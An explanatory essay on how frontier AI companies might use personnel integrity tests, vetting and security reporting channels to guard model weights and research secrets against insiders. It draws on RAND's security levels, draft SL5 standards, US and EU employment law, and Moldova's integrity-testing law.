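# Personnel Integrity Testing and Secure Channels for Reporting Security Issues at AI Companies

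## What integrity tests and security reporting channels are for

An integrity test is any procedure that checks whether a person acts honestly or follows security rules. A staged test records how an employee responds to an arranged situation, such as a fake bribe offer. An honesty questionnaire consists of written questions about attitudes to dishonesty or about personality. A security reporting channel lets an employee, a contractor or an outsider tell a responsible person about a weakness or a suspected theft. Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, have reason to consider both tests and channels, because a few hundred people at such a company may have enough access to copy or alter a model, and many security flaws are visible only to staff.

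The asset most worth stealing is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), sets out how to protect them, and most later work on the subject builds on it. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures long since surpassed. A thief avoids the training cost, and running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the report's lead author added that the developer can no longer monitor a stolen copy and that the thief can train away any restrictions it contains.

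Weights are terabytes in size, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone copies them. The techniques and design know-how behind AI progress are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An employee can give one of these secrets away in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier work to cover them.

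Even at a middling level of security, RAND would cap the number of people with access to the weights: 100 who may run their own code on them under a limit on how much data comes out, 50 who may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may make copies. Even a small group can carry a large risk of a leak. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a chief executive who has fifty employees and is 98 percent confident that any given one would not leak the weights. If all fifty can read the weights in full, and each decides independently, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The 98 percent is an illustration, and Nevo doubted that any executive could name fifty people who deserve that much confidence. A company can lower the risk by giving fewer people access. It can also try to raise the 98 percent, which is the purpose of an integrity test.

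Reporting channels fill a different gap by letting a security team learn of problems that only its colleagues have seen. For example, researchers may copy weights to a separate server for convenience, and RAND warns that such untracked copies can exist on a company's network. Someone on the same project probably knows about them. RAND also cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking secrets. In almost 40 percent of cases, somebody had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, though they may not have told anyone.

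### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

An insider is anyone with authorized access, including contractors, who could misuse it deliberately, under pressure, or through carelessness. Tests and reports work better against some of these kinds of misuse than others.

A malicious insider acts on purpose. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, claimed he did it only for money. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade after recruiters appealed to her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND stresses that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They may tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping them would slow it down, or tell one who wants more openness that it would increase transparency. The same convictions lead honest employees to complain, so a company that gives employees a credible way to do so probably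 makes them harder to recruit.

A coerced insider acts under threat, to themselves or to their family. An adversary can create the threat by persuading an employee to do something small, such as copying a single file, and then threatening to expose them unless they continue. A company learns little from an integrity test in January about an employee whom a stranger threatens in June. It may help more to give employees a way to admit the first mistake early without losing their jobs over it.

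RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to careless insiders who mean no harm. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the defenses of frontier AI companies, a misconfigured content management system at the AI company Anthropic exposed information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application later that month. An honesty questionnaire would not have caught either mistake, but a drill that checks whether people follow procedure might have, and so might a colleague who noticed the wrong setting and knew whom to tell.

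RAND asked experts to estimate the chance that a single operation of each kind would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. On rough average, they gave both bribery and extortion a 60 to 80 percent chance for the more capable crime syndicates and industrial spies, and above 80 percent for the most capable states. Placing a trained agent among the job applicants seemed much harder for the syndicates, at under 20 percent, but the estimate for the strongest states was still above 80 percent. These figures are opinions, and the experts differed far more over human spying than over ordinary hacking.

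A company's insider threat program combines vetting, monitoring, training and investigation. In RAND's version, the company checks every employee's background, rescreens people with sensitive access, teaches staff to recognize suspicious behavior and warns them that it will prosecute tampering. The industry's own advice is similar but includes less about individuals. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier AI firms, recommends minimal access rights, training, monitoring of user behavior, labels on sensitive data and a rule that at least two administrators must cooperate on critical tasks. It does not mention testing anyone's honesty.

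### Where the two measures enter the security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a company could probably stop. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures on testing, reporting or staff safety that begin here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
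| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Fake phishing messages to find staff who break the rules; rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Insider threat program; security risk reporting program |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Occasional employee integrity testing; instructions for reporting illegitimate access, if necessary outside the company |
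| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physical protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |

RAND considers SL5 out of reach for now. In its one-sentence description of the SL3 reporting program, RAND states that staff can easily report any security risk to leadership and that the company will investigate. The description includes no protection for the person who reports. RAND also suggests that at SL3 the security team try attacks on employees to see whether they report them. This amounts to a staged test, so testing in the broad sense begins well before SL4.

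The SL4 entry on "occasional employee integrity testing" is also short, and does not describe what the test should consist of, who should take it or how often. RAND says it is unclear how reliably the different approaches predict what a person will later do, but that at least some forms of testing deter misconduct. It cites no study for this, although it does refer to government programs for the measures listed just before. The claim about deterrence therefore depends on studies done elsewhere. Next to the testing entry, RAND asks companies to tell all employees clearly how and to whom to report suspected illegitimate access, and gives the FBI as an example for cases that involve a senior company official.

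The list rests on expert opinion, gathered with some care. RAND counts 32 interviewees in its chapter on method (its conclusion gives 31):

- 6 government specialists in information security
- 6 from the security industry
- 8 senior security staff of frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff of those companies
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations
- 2 experts on insider threats

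Two is a small number to set the standard for testing people. The researchers also drew on written sources, compiled 38 methods of attack, collected the feasibility estimates, held workshops and revised the lists of measures in several rounds. They started by placing each measure at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Under that rule alone, a test against bribery would belong at SL3, because the experts thought crime syndicates were well able to bribe people. RAND doesn't explain why it put integrity testing a level higher, but a likely reason is the harm such testing does to the workplace.

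The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The most controversial measures at these two levels were the ones the experts expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND does not name integrity testing among them, but a fake bribe offer from one's own employer is surely such a measure. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that security was impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

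For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a parallel five-level scale and introduce both measures earlier. Level 2 includes whistleblower reporting and protection, and explicitly requires that staff can raise security concerns without fear of reprisal. (A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger learned through work.) Level 3 adds spot checks on whether employees follow security rules, and level 4 adds surveillance for insider risk, compulsory vacations and a duty to report relationships. This order makes sense because the researchers judge that many level 2 measures require few resources for the security they provide, while constraints on daily work become noticeable at level 3 and severe above it. Their experts also disagreed about the measures that burden productivity and culture. Both sides mostly accepted that strong security is needed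 and that it imposes these burdens, but they disagreed about whether a given secret justifies them.

### The level companies have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, gives the best current estimate, which is that frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3. Anthropic also has a few defenses that meet or approach SL4, such as technical controls that allow only approved programs to run and limit how much data can leave its network. The estimate is one outsider's reading of company documents and press reports, without an independent audit, and a company at SL3 overall may still lack a particular SL3 measure.

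Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious. They think many developers have probably put in place the measures at levels 1 and 2 of their scale, and that security-conscious defense firms already manage level 3, which AI companies could begin now. The April breach suggests that caution is warranted. An unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, on the day the company began its limited release. SL3 is the level at which a company should be able to cope with insiders, including contractors.

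If the SL3 estimate is right, a typical frontier company should have a reporting program and an insider threat program, but RAND would not yet expect it to run integrity tests. Demand for both kinds of work seems to be growing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, and concludes that the gap between AI adoption and readiness to secure it is widening. The leaders ranked sharing information and incident reports among companies and government second in importance of all the areas they considered. Personnel vetting was on the list of priorities but not in the top ten for importance. Three of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells security assessments, which bears more on their advice about audits than on these two items.

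### Who checks whom

In an integrity test, the company picks an employee, arranges a situation and judges the result. A reporting channel can also help the company check its employees, for example when someone reports a colleague who copies files at night, and management will usually welcome such a report. But employees can also use the channel to check the company, by reporting that managers tolerate untracked copies of the model weights or that an executive has given an outsider access.

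RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes paying some or all of a company's leaders for access, often in secret. The experts gave the most capable states a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding at this against an average technology company. A reporting channel that ends with those same leaders is useless in this case, which is the practical argument for instructions that mention the FBI.

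Governments could also rely on such reports. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches three systems for making AI companies meet security standards. The strictest, which a government agency would enforce, uses whistleblower reporting and protections, along with audits, inspections and government penetration tests, to verify that a company complies. An employee who reports this way does part of an inspector's work but usually lacks an inspector's independence, because the company still pays their salary and its insider threat staff may hold their access logs and screening file. Whether the law forbids punishing the employee depends on what the report is about and who receives it.

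## Deciding who is tested, how often and within what legal limits

RAND calls for occasional integrity testing at SL4 but does not specify who should be tested or how often. Companies face the same choices over screening, the background checks they run before granting access and repeat while the access lasts, and the guidance on screening is much more detailed. The steps in that guidance also work for integrity tests. A company ranks positions by the harm their access allows, sets the depth of the checks for each rank, chooses how often to repeat them, and decides which events should trigger an early check.

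*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance written for AI companies. It is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it heavily. They drafted it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose members include security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, by 2028 or 2029.

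### Ranking positions

Under the draft standard, a company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and the systems that secure them. Ordinary corporate staff are at SenL-1 and custodians of the weights at SenL-5. The company reviews the levels every year and whenever a job's duties change significantly. Because levels are assigned by job, everyone in the same job faces the same checks, which also strengthens the company's legal position.

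| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations that begin here |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | As above, plus interviews with the person and with references | Notice of travel, acceptance of the two-person rule |
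| SenL-5 | As above, with intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The top level covers more people than the word "custodian" suggests. Thiergart and colleagues place all the hardware and workstations of the protected network in hardened rooms called Red Zones, where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, so a researcher with SenL-4 needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit. Since companies would develop and train their models on this network, they would have to either put many researchers through the deepest vetting or employ many escorts.

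Access to weights is also a poor guide to who knows the research secrets, so a researcher who has never touched the weights may belong in a high rank. RAND warned in its later work on algorithmic insights that these secrets can leak even through a screen that someone else can see. Some non-employees may also belong in a high rank. At SL4, RAND wants companies to vet investors thoroughly, because an investor could press the company to weaken its security.

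The personnel controls in the draft standard include no integrity tests. Thiergart and colleagues leave the details to a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (November 2025), which they say covers the definitions of the levels, vetting procedures, pass/fail criteria, monitoring techniques and thresholds for action. They do not mention integrity tests in that description either. One contributor to the framework, posting in an online forum as luiscosio, described it as a practical clearance system in which a company labels its assets by sensitivity and ties each label to rules on access, logging and two-person control.

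### How deep the checks go

The draft standard requires a "Private SF-86" at every level. The original SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, runs to more than a hundred pages and covers past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use, criminal record and some aspects of mental health. In the private version, the company checks the answers against whatever sources it can lawfully use. For the top two levels, it also interviews the person and their references about the person's character and reliability.

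An office assistant at SenL-1 would therefore disclose much the same information as a custodian of the weights. This much disclosure is hard to justify by the harm an assistant could do, and it conflicts with the draft's summary, in which vetting begins with "baseline checks". The government draws more distinctions. RAND's guide to federal vetting describes separate decisions about whether a person is suitable for employment, for a position of public trust, and for a clearance or sensitive position.

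RAND's own scheme for AI companies is simpler. A company at SL4 keeps the background checks and rescreening of SL3 and adds a two-tier program. The lower tier covers anyone with access to internal resources such as the network or the code. It follows the National Insider Threat Policy, which US agencies that handle classified information must apply, and involves monitoring computers, training staff and combining security data with personnel records. The upper tier covers people with direct access to the weights, and RAND wants it to match the US Personnel Reliability Program.

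The Personnel Reliability Program is the Defense Department's system for people who work with nuclear weapons. A certifying official, often a commander, reviews a candidate's security investigation, personnel file and medical records, interviews the candidate and decides whether to certify them. Evaluation continues after certification, and supervisors, colleagues and the certified person must all report anything that could affect that person's reliability, such as heavy drinking. The official can suspend someone from nuclear duties for a short time or remove them permanently. Defense Department policy treats removal as a safety measure, not a punishment.

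This last feature is probably the most useful for an AI company to copy. An engineer with gambling debts has more reason to tell the company about them if the result is a few months on other work at full pay rather than dismissal. Other parts of the program would work less well at a private company, which cannot demand medical records as the military does and whose staff can leave for a competitor. RAND acknowledges part of this difference when it adds that the upper tier should have support from counterintelligence agencies "if possible".

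### How often, and what triggers an early check

Thiergart and colleagues would have companies rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The difference is small, since over four years someone at the lowest level is rechecked twice and someone at the highest level three times. RAND is much stricter even at SL3, where it calls for extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access. Neither document gives evidence for its intervals.

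Government checks have traditionally been far less frequent. The federal security rules for cloud services, which Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)* reproduces, call for a new investigation in the fifth year for a top secret clearance, the tenth for secret and the fifteenth for confidential. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle, the average wait until the next check is half the interval between checks. The average wait is therefore 3 months under RAND's rule, 6.5 months at SenL-5, 9 months at SenL-1 and two and a half years for a top secret clearance.

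These waits are the reason to check continuously. Route Fifty (2019), a news site for state and local officials, described a Defense Department pilot that ran continuous evaluation on 3,370 government employees. Of these, 21.7 percent had failed to report derogatory information that had come up since their last evaluation. For about 100 people, 3 percent of the total, the information was serious enough to suspend or revoke their clearance. The article argues for continuous vetting, and derogatory information is far less serious than espionage. Still, the pilot shows that people with clearances often fail to report their own problems, even when they have a duty to. It also suggests that only about one in seven of the unreported problems was that serious, so an alert should start a review and not decide its outcome.

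Under the draft standard, a check is brought forward when an employee moves to a job with a higher sensitivity level or when continuous monitoring picks up a "triggering event". The company may also suspend a person's access when signs of risk appear. The draft reproduces guidance from the US standards agency NIST that conflicts with coworkers and a pattern of disgruntled behavior often precede some types of insider crime. NIST adds that using personnel records to look for such signs raises serious privacy concerns and that lawyers should take part. An employee who keeps complaining about weak security can also look disgruntled, so a company should not let a complaint alone trigger a check.

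A fixed interval works for background checks because people cannot easily change their records before the date, but a staged test has to come as a surprise, so random selection within a rank is better. Suppose a company draws eight names a year from the 20 people whom RAND would allow to copy the weights, and puts each name back after the draw. Each person has a 0.95^8, or about 66 percent, chance of going the whole year without a test, but nobody can be sure of avoiding one, even someone tested last week. A documented draw also helps the company answer an accusation that it picked someone for their nationality or opinions.

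### Contractors

The reported unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows why the ranking has to extend beyond employees. The original report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. This person said that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access. Fortune (2026) reported that the group communicated in a private Discord chat and got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that the group reportedly used this member's credentials and kept using the model for purposes other than cybersecurity, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

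Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' environments. The company also said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web. The group apparently used the model without copying its weights, so RAND's rule that no third party may have access to the weights would not have prevented the incident. A different RAND rule, from SL3, is more relevant because it requires any supplier whose staff or services could reach sensitive material to have security comparable to the company's own.

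Thiergart and colleagues propose giving the staff of outside developers their own sensitivity levels, writing security requirements into contracts and extending them to subcontractors. Vendors who enter a Red Zone need an escort, and the company logs what they do. But an escort doesn't help when a contractor works remotely through an ordinary account, and a background check would probably have found nothing against a curious person with a clean record. Tying each account to a specific device might have stopped the group. An unannounced drill to check whether contractors lend out their access, a mild form of staged test, might also have stopped it.

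### What US law allows

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test, and from using the results of such tests. It applies to polygraphs, voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge honesty. Federal, state and local governments are exempt, and federal agencies may test the staff of certain defense and intelligence contractors.

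The exception that matters to an AI company covers specific losses, such as theft or industrial espionage. After such a loss, an employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects they were involved. The employer must explain the grounds in writing beforehand. It cannot dismiss someone for the test result or for refusing the test without other evidence. Routine polygraphs for everyone at SenL-5 would therefore be illegal, and their accuracy is also in doubt.

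The federal act does not cover written honesty questionnaires or staged tests, but state law may. Massachusetts bans lie detector tests in employment and defines them to include written examinations that serve to detect deception. Rhode Island permits written tests only if they are not the main basis for an employment decision. In California, where several frontier companies have their headquarters, the constitutional right to privacy binds private employers, and recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it is a crime. A company that films a fake bribe offer there without taking legal advice could therefore break the law.

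Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background check from a screening firm must first tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. Before acting on a bad report, it must give the person a copy and a summary of their rights, so they have a chance to correct mistakes. California adds stricter rules on investigative reports and limits the use of criminal records in hiring. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue over violations. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in these two states as an unsolved problem.

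Disability law limits how closely a company can copy the government's forms. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer ask about an employee's health only when the job makes the question necessary, and a federal appeals court held in 2005 that a personality test designed to diagnose mental disorders counted as a medical examination. A private employer therefore takes a legal risk if it copies the mental health section of the SF-86 or uses any honesty questionnaire built from clinical material.

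The hardest legal limits concern national origin and citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin, which includes ancestry. The Immigration and Nationality Act separately bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship against U.S. citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Title VII also covers engineers on temporary work visas, but the citizenship protection does not. Both statutes make exceptions for security requirements imposed by the government, for example through a federal contract or a national security program. A company's own rule against people born in a certain country does not qualify. Employers must also avoid discrimination when they carry out checks the law requires. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control procedures discriminated against some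 non-citizen workers.

### What EU law allows

For staff in Dublin or Paris, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for every check. Consent rarely provides one, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. Most companies must instead show that their interest in security outweighs the intrusion, and must assess the impact before any systematic monitoring. A company may process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law permits it, so an American schedule of repeated criminal checks may have no legal basis in some countries. National law can also add conditions, as in Germany, where a works council has a say over staff questionnaires and monitoring software.

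Covert tests are harder still. The European Court of Human Rights has held that employees should normally know in advance that their employer may monitor them, though in a 2019 Spanish case it accepted hidden cameras where the employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft. By analogy, a staged test of someone under specific suspicion would be easier to defend than random tests of a whole department. A company that wants random tests should at least tell staff that it runs them.

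Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, so a company could not use it to protect property. Using software to detect guilt or nervousness during a security interview would therefore very likely be illegal, though a human interviewer may still form an impression.

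### Gladstone AI's case for more intrusive vetting

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, argued that ordinary corporate vetting is far too weak and that people who work on the most advanced models need much more intrusive vetting. It also claimed that the Chinese government pressures researchers who have family in China. A clean record and sincere loyalty to the employer give little protection if a state threatens an employee's parents.

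Some evidence supports the mechanism. RAND's evidence on coercion includes a press report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening their families, and a Freedom House study of how China reaches its critics abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges citizens to assist intelligence work. None of this shows how many AI researchers have come under such pressure or how many gave in. In the best-known AI case, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 with stealing trade secrets while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. The indictment described a job offer and a start-up, but no threats to his family. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes had no relatives in the countries they spied for.

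The objection about discrimination is therefore practical as well as moral. A rule that treats relatives in China as a warning sign flags every researcher who has them, without identifying the few who are under pressure. It also misses people whom a foreign service recruits with money or ideology. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, ended amid complaints of bias after several cases against academics collapsed. An employee who expects the same treatment has good reason to hide an approach by a foreign official, which is what the company most needs to hear about.

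Vetting could make recruitment much harder. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Long forms and delays put off other applicants as well. Government agencies have enough trouble with this that RAND studied how applicants experience federal vetting and how to improve it without weakening the assessment. RAND (2026) also published a reference sheet because people often misunderstand the process. A candidate with offers from three AI companies can choose the one that asks the fewest questions, so the first company to adopt intrusive vetting risks losing candidates to its competitors.

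The US government's experience shows the privacy risk of keeping background files on staff. RAND describes the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which held federal background files, as the largest in the history of US federal data. The files included completed SF-86 forms, which listed the debts, relatives and past troubles of millions of people. An AI company that collects private versions of the form would hold information that others could use to recruit or blackmail its staff, and would have to protect it almost as carefully as its model weights.

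I accept only the part of Gladstone's argument that says coercion through relatives is a real method and a company should plan for it. The rest doesn't justify screening by origin. A company could ask everyone at a given rank the same questions about foreign contacts and pressure, promise not to fire anyone solely for an honest answer, and offer help to anyone under threat.

### Whether companies can do this alone

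Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. A company cannot search intelligence files, ask a foreign security service about an applicant or find out that an applicant's friend is a known intelligence officer. It also lacks the government's legal power over people who lie on the form. A false statement on a real SF-86 is a federal crime. The draft has no agreed standard for an equivalent check on staff in other countries.

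They suggest that companies could obtain government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. *Personnel Screening* (SL5 Task Force, 2026), a later web version of the screening control updated in June, sets out two paths instead. A formal partnership would use government investigators and decisions, and would give the strongest assurance, but might need new legal authority. The other path, which a company can take by itself, keeps the sensitivity levels. The web version no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews, and it describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research, so the task force seems to have become less sure of its answer.

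Gekker and colleagues also say that companies and governments need to cooperate on vetting personnel for sensitive AI work, because no single company can handle the threats they face from nations. Governments could help without granting full clearances. For example, the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), a British government framework for industry, sets standards for screening before vetting, continued monitoring, investigations and security culture. A comparable framework for AI companies could reduce the competitive disadvantage for the first company to adopt such measures.

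Government involvement also has drawbacks. Clearances can exclude foreign researchers whom a company already trusts, and a state that decides who may work on frontier models gains considerable power over the companies and employees who criticize it. If the company also limits access, private screening is probably enough against the crime syndicates and industrial spies that SL3 is meant to stop, but probably not against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues partly concede this when they cite the limits of private vetting to justify the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to approve any critical operation on the weights. Under that rule, a spy who passes every check still needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

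## Designing and running an integrity test

A background check covers only what a person has already done, but most known insiders turn against their employer after joining, as Martin and Mercer (2025) note in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies lessons from human insiders to AI systems. An integrity test tries to observe how someone behaves now. Martin and Mercer list integrity as one of four parts of trustworthiness, alongside good intentions, competence and consistency, and a badly designed test can measure the wrong part. For example, an engineer who clicks on a fake invoice may be honest but bad at spotting fakes. They also warn that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence, so a company has few proven designs to copy.

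### Questionnaires, interviews and polygraphs

A direct honesty questionnaire has explicit questions about dishonesty, such as how common the person thinks employee theft is, whether a first-time thief should be fired, and what the person has taken from past employers. These questions are based on the idea that people who steal tend to think that everyone does it and that it deserves little punishment. A personality-based questionnaire has a less obvious purpose. Its questions cover risk-taking, dependability and respect for rules, and a scoring key is used to turn the pattern of answers into an estimate of how likely the person is to misbehave at work.

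Employers have mostly used these questionnaires for jobs where the main worries are petty theft and absence. An AI company worries about rarer, more deliberate misconduct, and its staff can easily guess the right answer to a question about stealing. Questions about the job itself would probably be more useful. For example, some engineers feel that they own the code they wrote, so a company could ask whether it is acceptable to keep a copy when leaving.

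In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions in the same order and scores the answers on a fixed scale. For example, the interviewer might ask what the person did the last time a security rule held up their work. Unlike a questionnaire, an interview lets people explain themselves. Their answers show judgment and candor, but also depend on how well they talk.

A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner compares reactions to relevant questions with reactions to control questions. It measures arousal, which an honest person may also feel when accused of lying. US law prohibits routine polygraphs at private companies, and some governments also face limits on using them. In April 2018, Moldova's Constitutional Court struck down a compulsory lie detector test for candidates to lead the country's National Integrity Authority,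 according to *Moldovan top court declares unconstitutional lie detector test for aspirants* (Moldpres, 2018).

### Staged tests

A phishing drill, which RAND expects from SL2 upward, is the mildest staged test. The security team sends a fake message and records who clicks, who enters a password and who reports the message. The drill mainly measures attention, not whether people learn anything from it.

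A simulated approach is much closer to the threat that worries AI companies. A tester poses as a recruiter, a consultant or someone offering a bribe, and the company checks whether the employee refuses and whether they report the contact. Refusal and reporting need separate scores because an employee can do one without the other.

A company can stage suspicious conduct to test whether bystanders report it. A tester might follow someone through a locked door without a badge, or ask an employee to run a job for them under the employee's account. The tester should be an outsider, because colleagues may keep distrusting an employee who played this role. Someone who doesn't report the conduct may not have noticed it, so the company has to ask what they noticed before drawing conclusions.

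A decoy file is one that nobody has a reason to open. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has permission to use, with an alert that goes off if anyone touches the files. Most employees would not know which decoys exist. RAND says that decoys are controversial and that many experts believe they are ineffective, but it still calls for high-quality, closely monitored ones at SL4. It does not give the experts' reasons, but one may be that an insider who works with the real weights already knows where they are and has no need to search. Backup software and curious colleagues can also set off the alert, so an alert is a reason to read the logs but poor evidence of disloyalty.

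A company can also test its defenses against insiders without testing anyone's honesty. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an outside team employee credentials and having it try to steal the weights as a dishonest employee would. A company should run this test before offering any fake bribe, because it tempts nobody, and if the team cannot get the weights out, it matters less whether one engineer would sell them.

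### Random and targeted tests in police forces

Police forces have long used staged tests. In a typical test, an undercover officer poses as a member of the public and hands in a found wallet full of cash, which the officer on duty should record and store. Another sends officers to an apartment where drugs and money lie in plain view. New York's police department expanded its testing in the mid-1990s, after the Mollen Commission, an official inquiry, exposed officers who robbed drug dealers.

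In a targeted test, investigators act on a complaint or other information about a particular officer and recreate the situation in which the officer supposedly misbehaved. In a random test, anyone in a unit or rank may be tested, including people whom nobody suspects, but most of the effort goes to testing honest officers. Laws differ on whether suspicion is necessary. The police statute in New South Wales, Australia, lets the commissioner test a particular officer or a class of officers, while Australia's federal rules for its own law enforcement agencies require reasonable suspicion about the person.

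When an AI company randomly tests people it doesn't suspect, the test should involve a mild temptation and light consequences. A targeted test can go further because the company has a reason for it. But if the company suspects a crime, it should talk to its lawyers and probably the police first, because a clumsy test could warn the suspect or spoil the evidence.

### Moldova's testing law

Moldova's Law on Professional Integrity Testing, passed in December 2013, shows what a complete set of rules looks like and how it can fail. The law covered the staff of ministries, courts, prosecutors' offices, the central bank and many other public bodies. Officers of the National Anticorruption Center did most of the testing, while the intelligence service tested the Center's own staff.

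Hoppe (2014), in *Integrity Testing*, a paper for the Council of Europe, reproduces the full text. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Each institution told its employees, against signature, that they might face a test.
2. The Center chose whom to test by looking at corruption risks, tips it had received and requests from the heads of institutions.
3. A manager at the Center approved a confidential plan. It set out the reasons for the test, the people involved, the scene and the possible reactions of both sides.
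4. Testers acted out the scene under false identities and had to record it.
5. To pass, an official had to show integrity and report any offer to management without delay.
6. The Center sent a failed result to the disciplinary body within ten working days. An official who had gone along with corruption had to lose their job, but could appeal to a court.

Some details are worth copying. The law barred using test results as evidence in criminal trials against the person tested, and it required testers to destroy recordings after the case ended. Management could count a pass in favor of a promotion and had to tell staff, without naming anyone, that a test had taken place. Other details are less attractive, such as a rule that an official who failed could not resign until the disciplinary case was over. Hoppe doubted that rule and thought a limit of three to six months would be easier to defend.

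In June 2014, four Communist members of parliament challenged the law over its use against judges. The Constitutional Court asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, and the Commission responded with its *Amicus Curiae Brief for the Constitutional Court of Moldova* (2014). *Newsletter no. 4* (2014) from CRJM, a Moldovan legal nonprofit, summarizes the Commission's objections. The Center could start a test without any objective reason to suspect the judge, and the duty "not to admit" acts of corruption was too vague for anyone to know what would violate it. The judge could not examine the evidence because it was confidential, and outside control amounted to little more than annual statistics for parliament.

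Hoppe wrote his defense of testing at the request of the Anticorruption Center. He argued that a failed test leads only to a finding that the person does not meet the standards of the office, not to a fine or prison sentence. The Commission had thought that a procedure that can end in a judge's dismissal needs safeguards like those of a criminal trial. Hoppe also argued that there was reason enough to suspect officials whom nobody had yet identified, because more than a quarter of Moldovans in a survey had experienced bribery in public administration. An AI company can't use this argument, since nothing suggests that misconduct is nearly as common among its engineers.

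In April 2015, the court largely sided with the Commission. According to CRJM's *Newsletter no 6* (2015), the court found that testers had unlimited discretion and that officials could defend themselves only after being punished. It objected to covert recording without a judge's permission and to automatic dismissal regardless of how serious the violation was. It found that a confidential plan the Center approved for itself was not proper authorization. It also held that the institution that employs officials, not an anticorruption agency, should judge their work.

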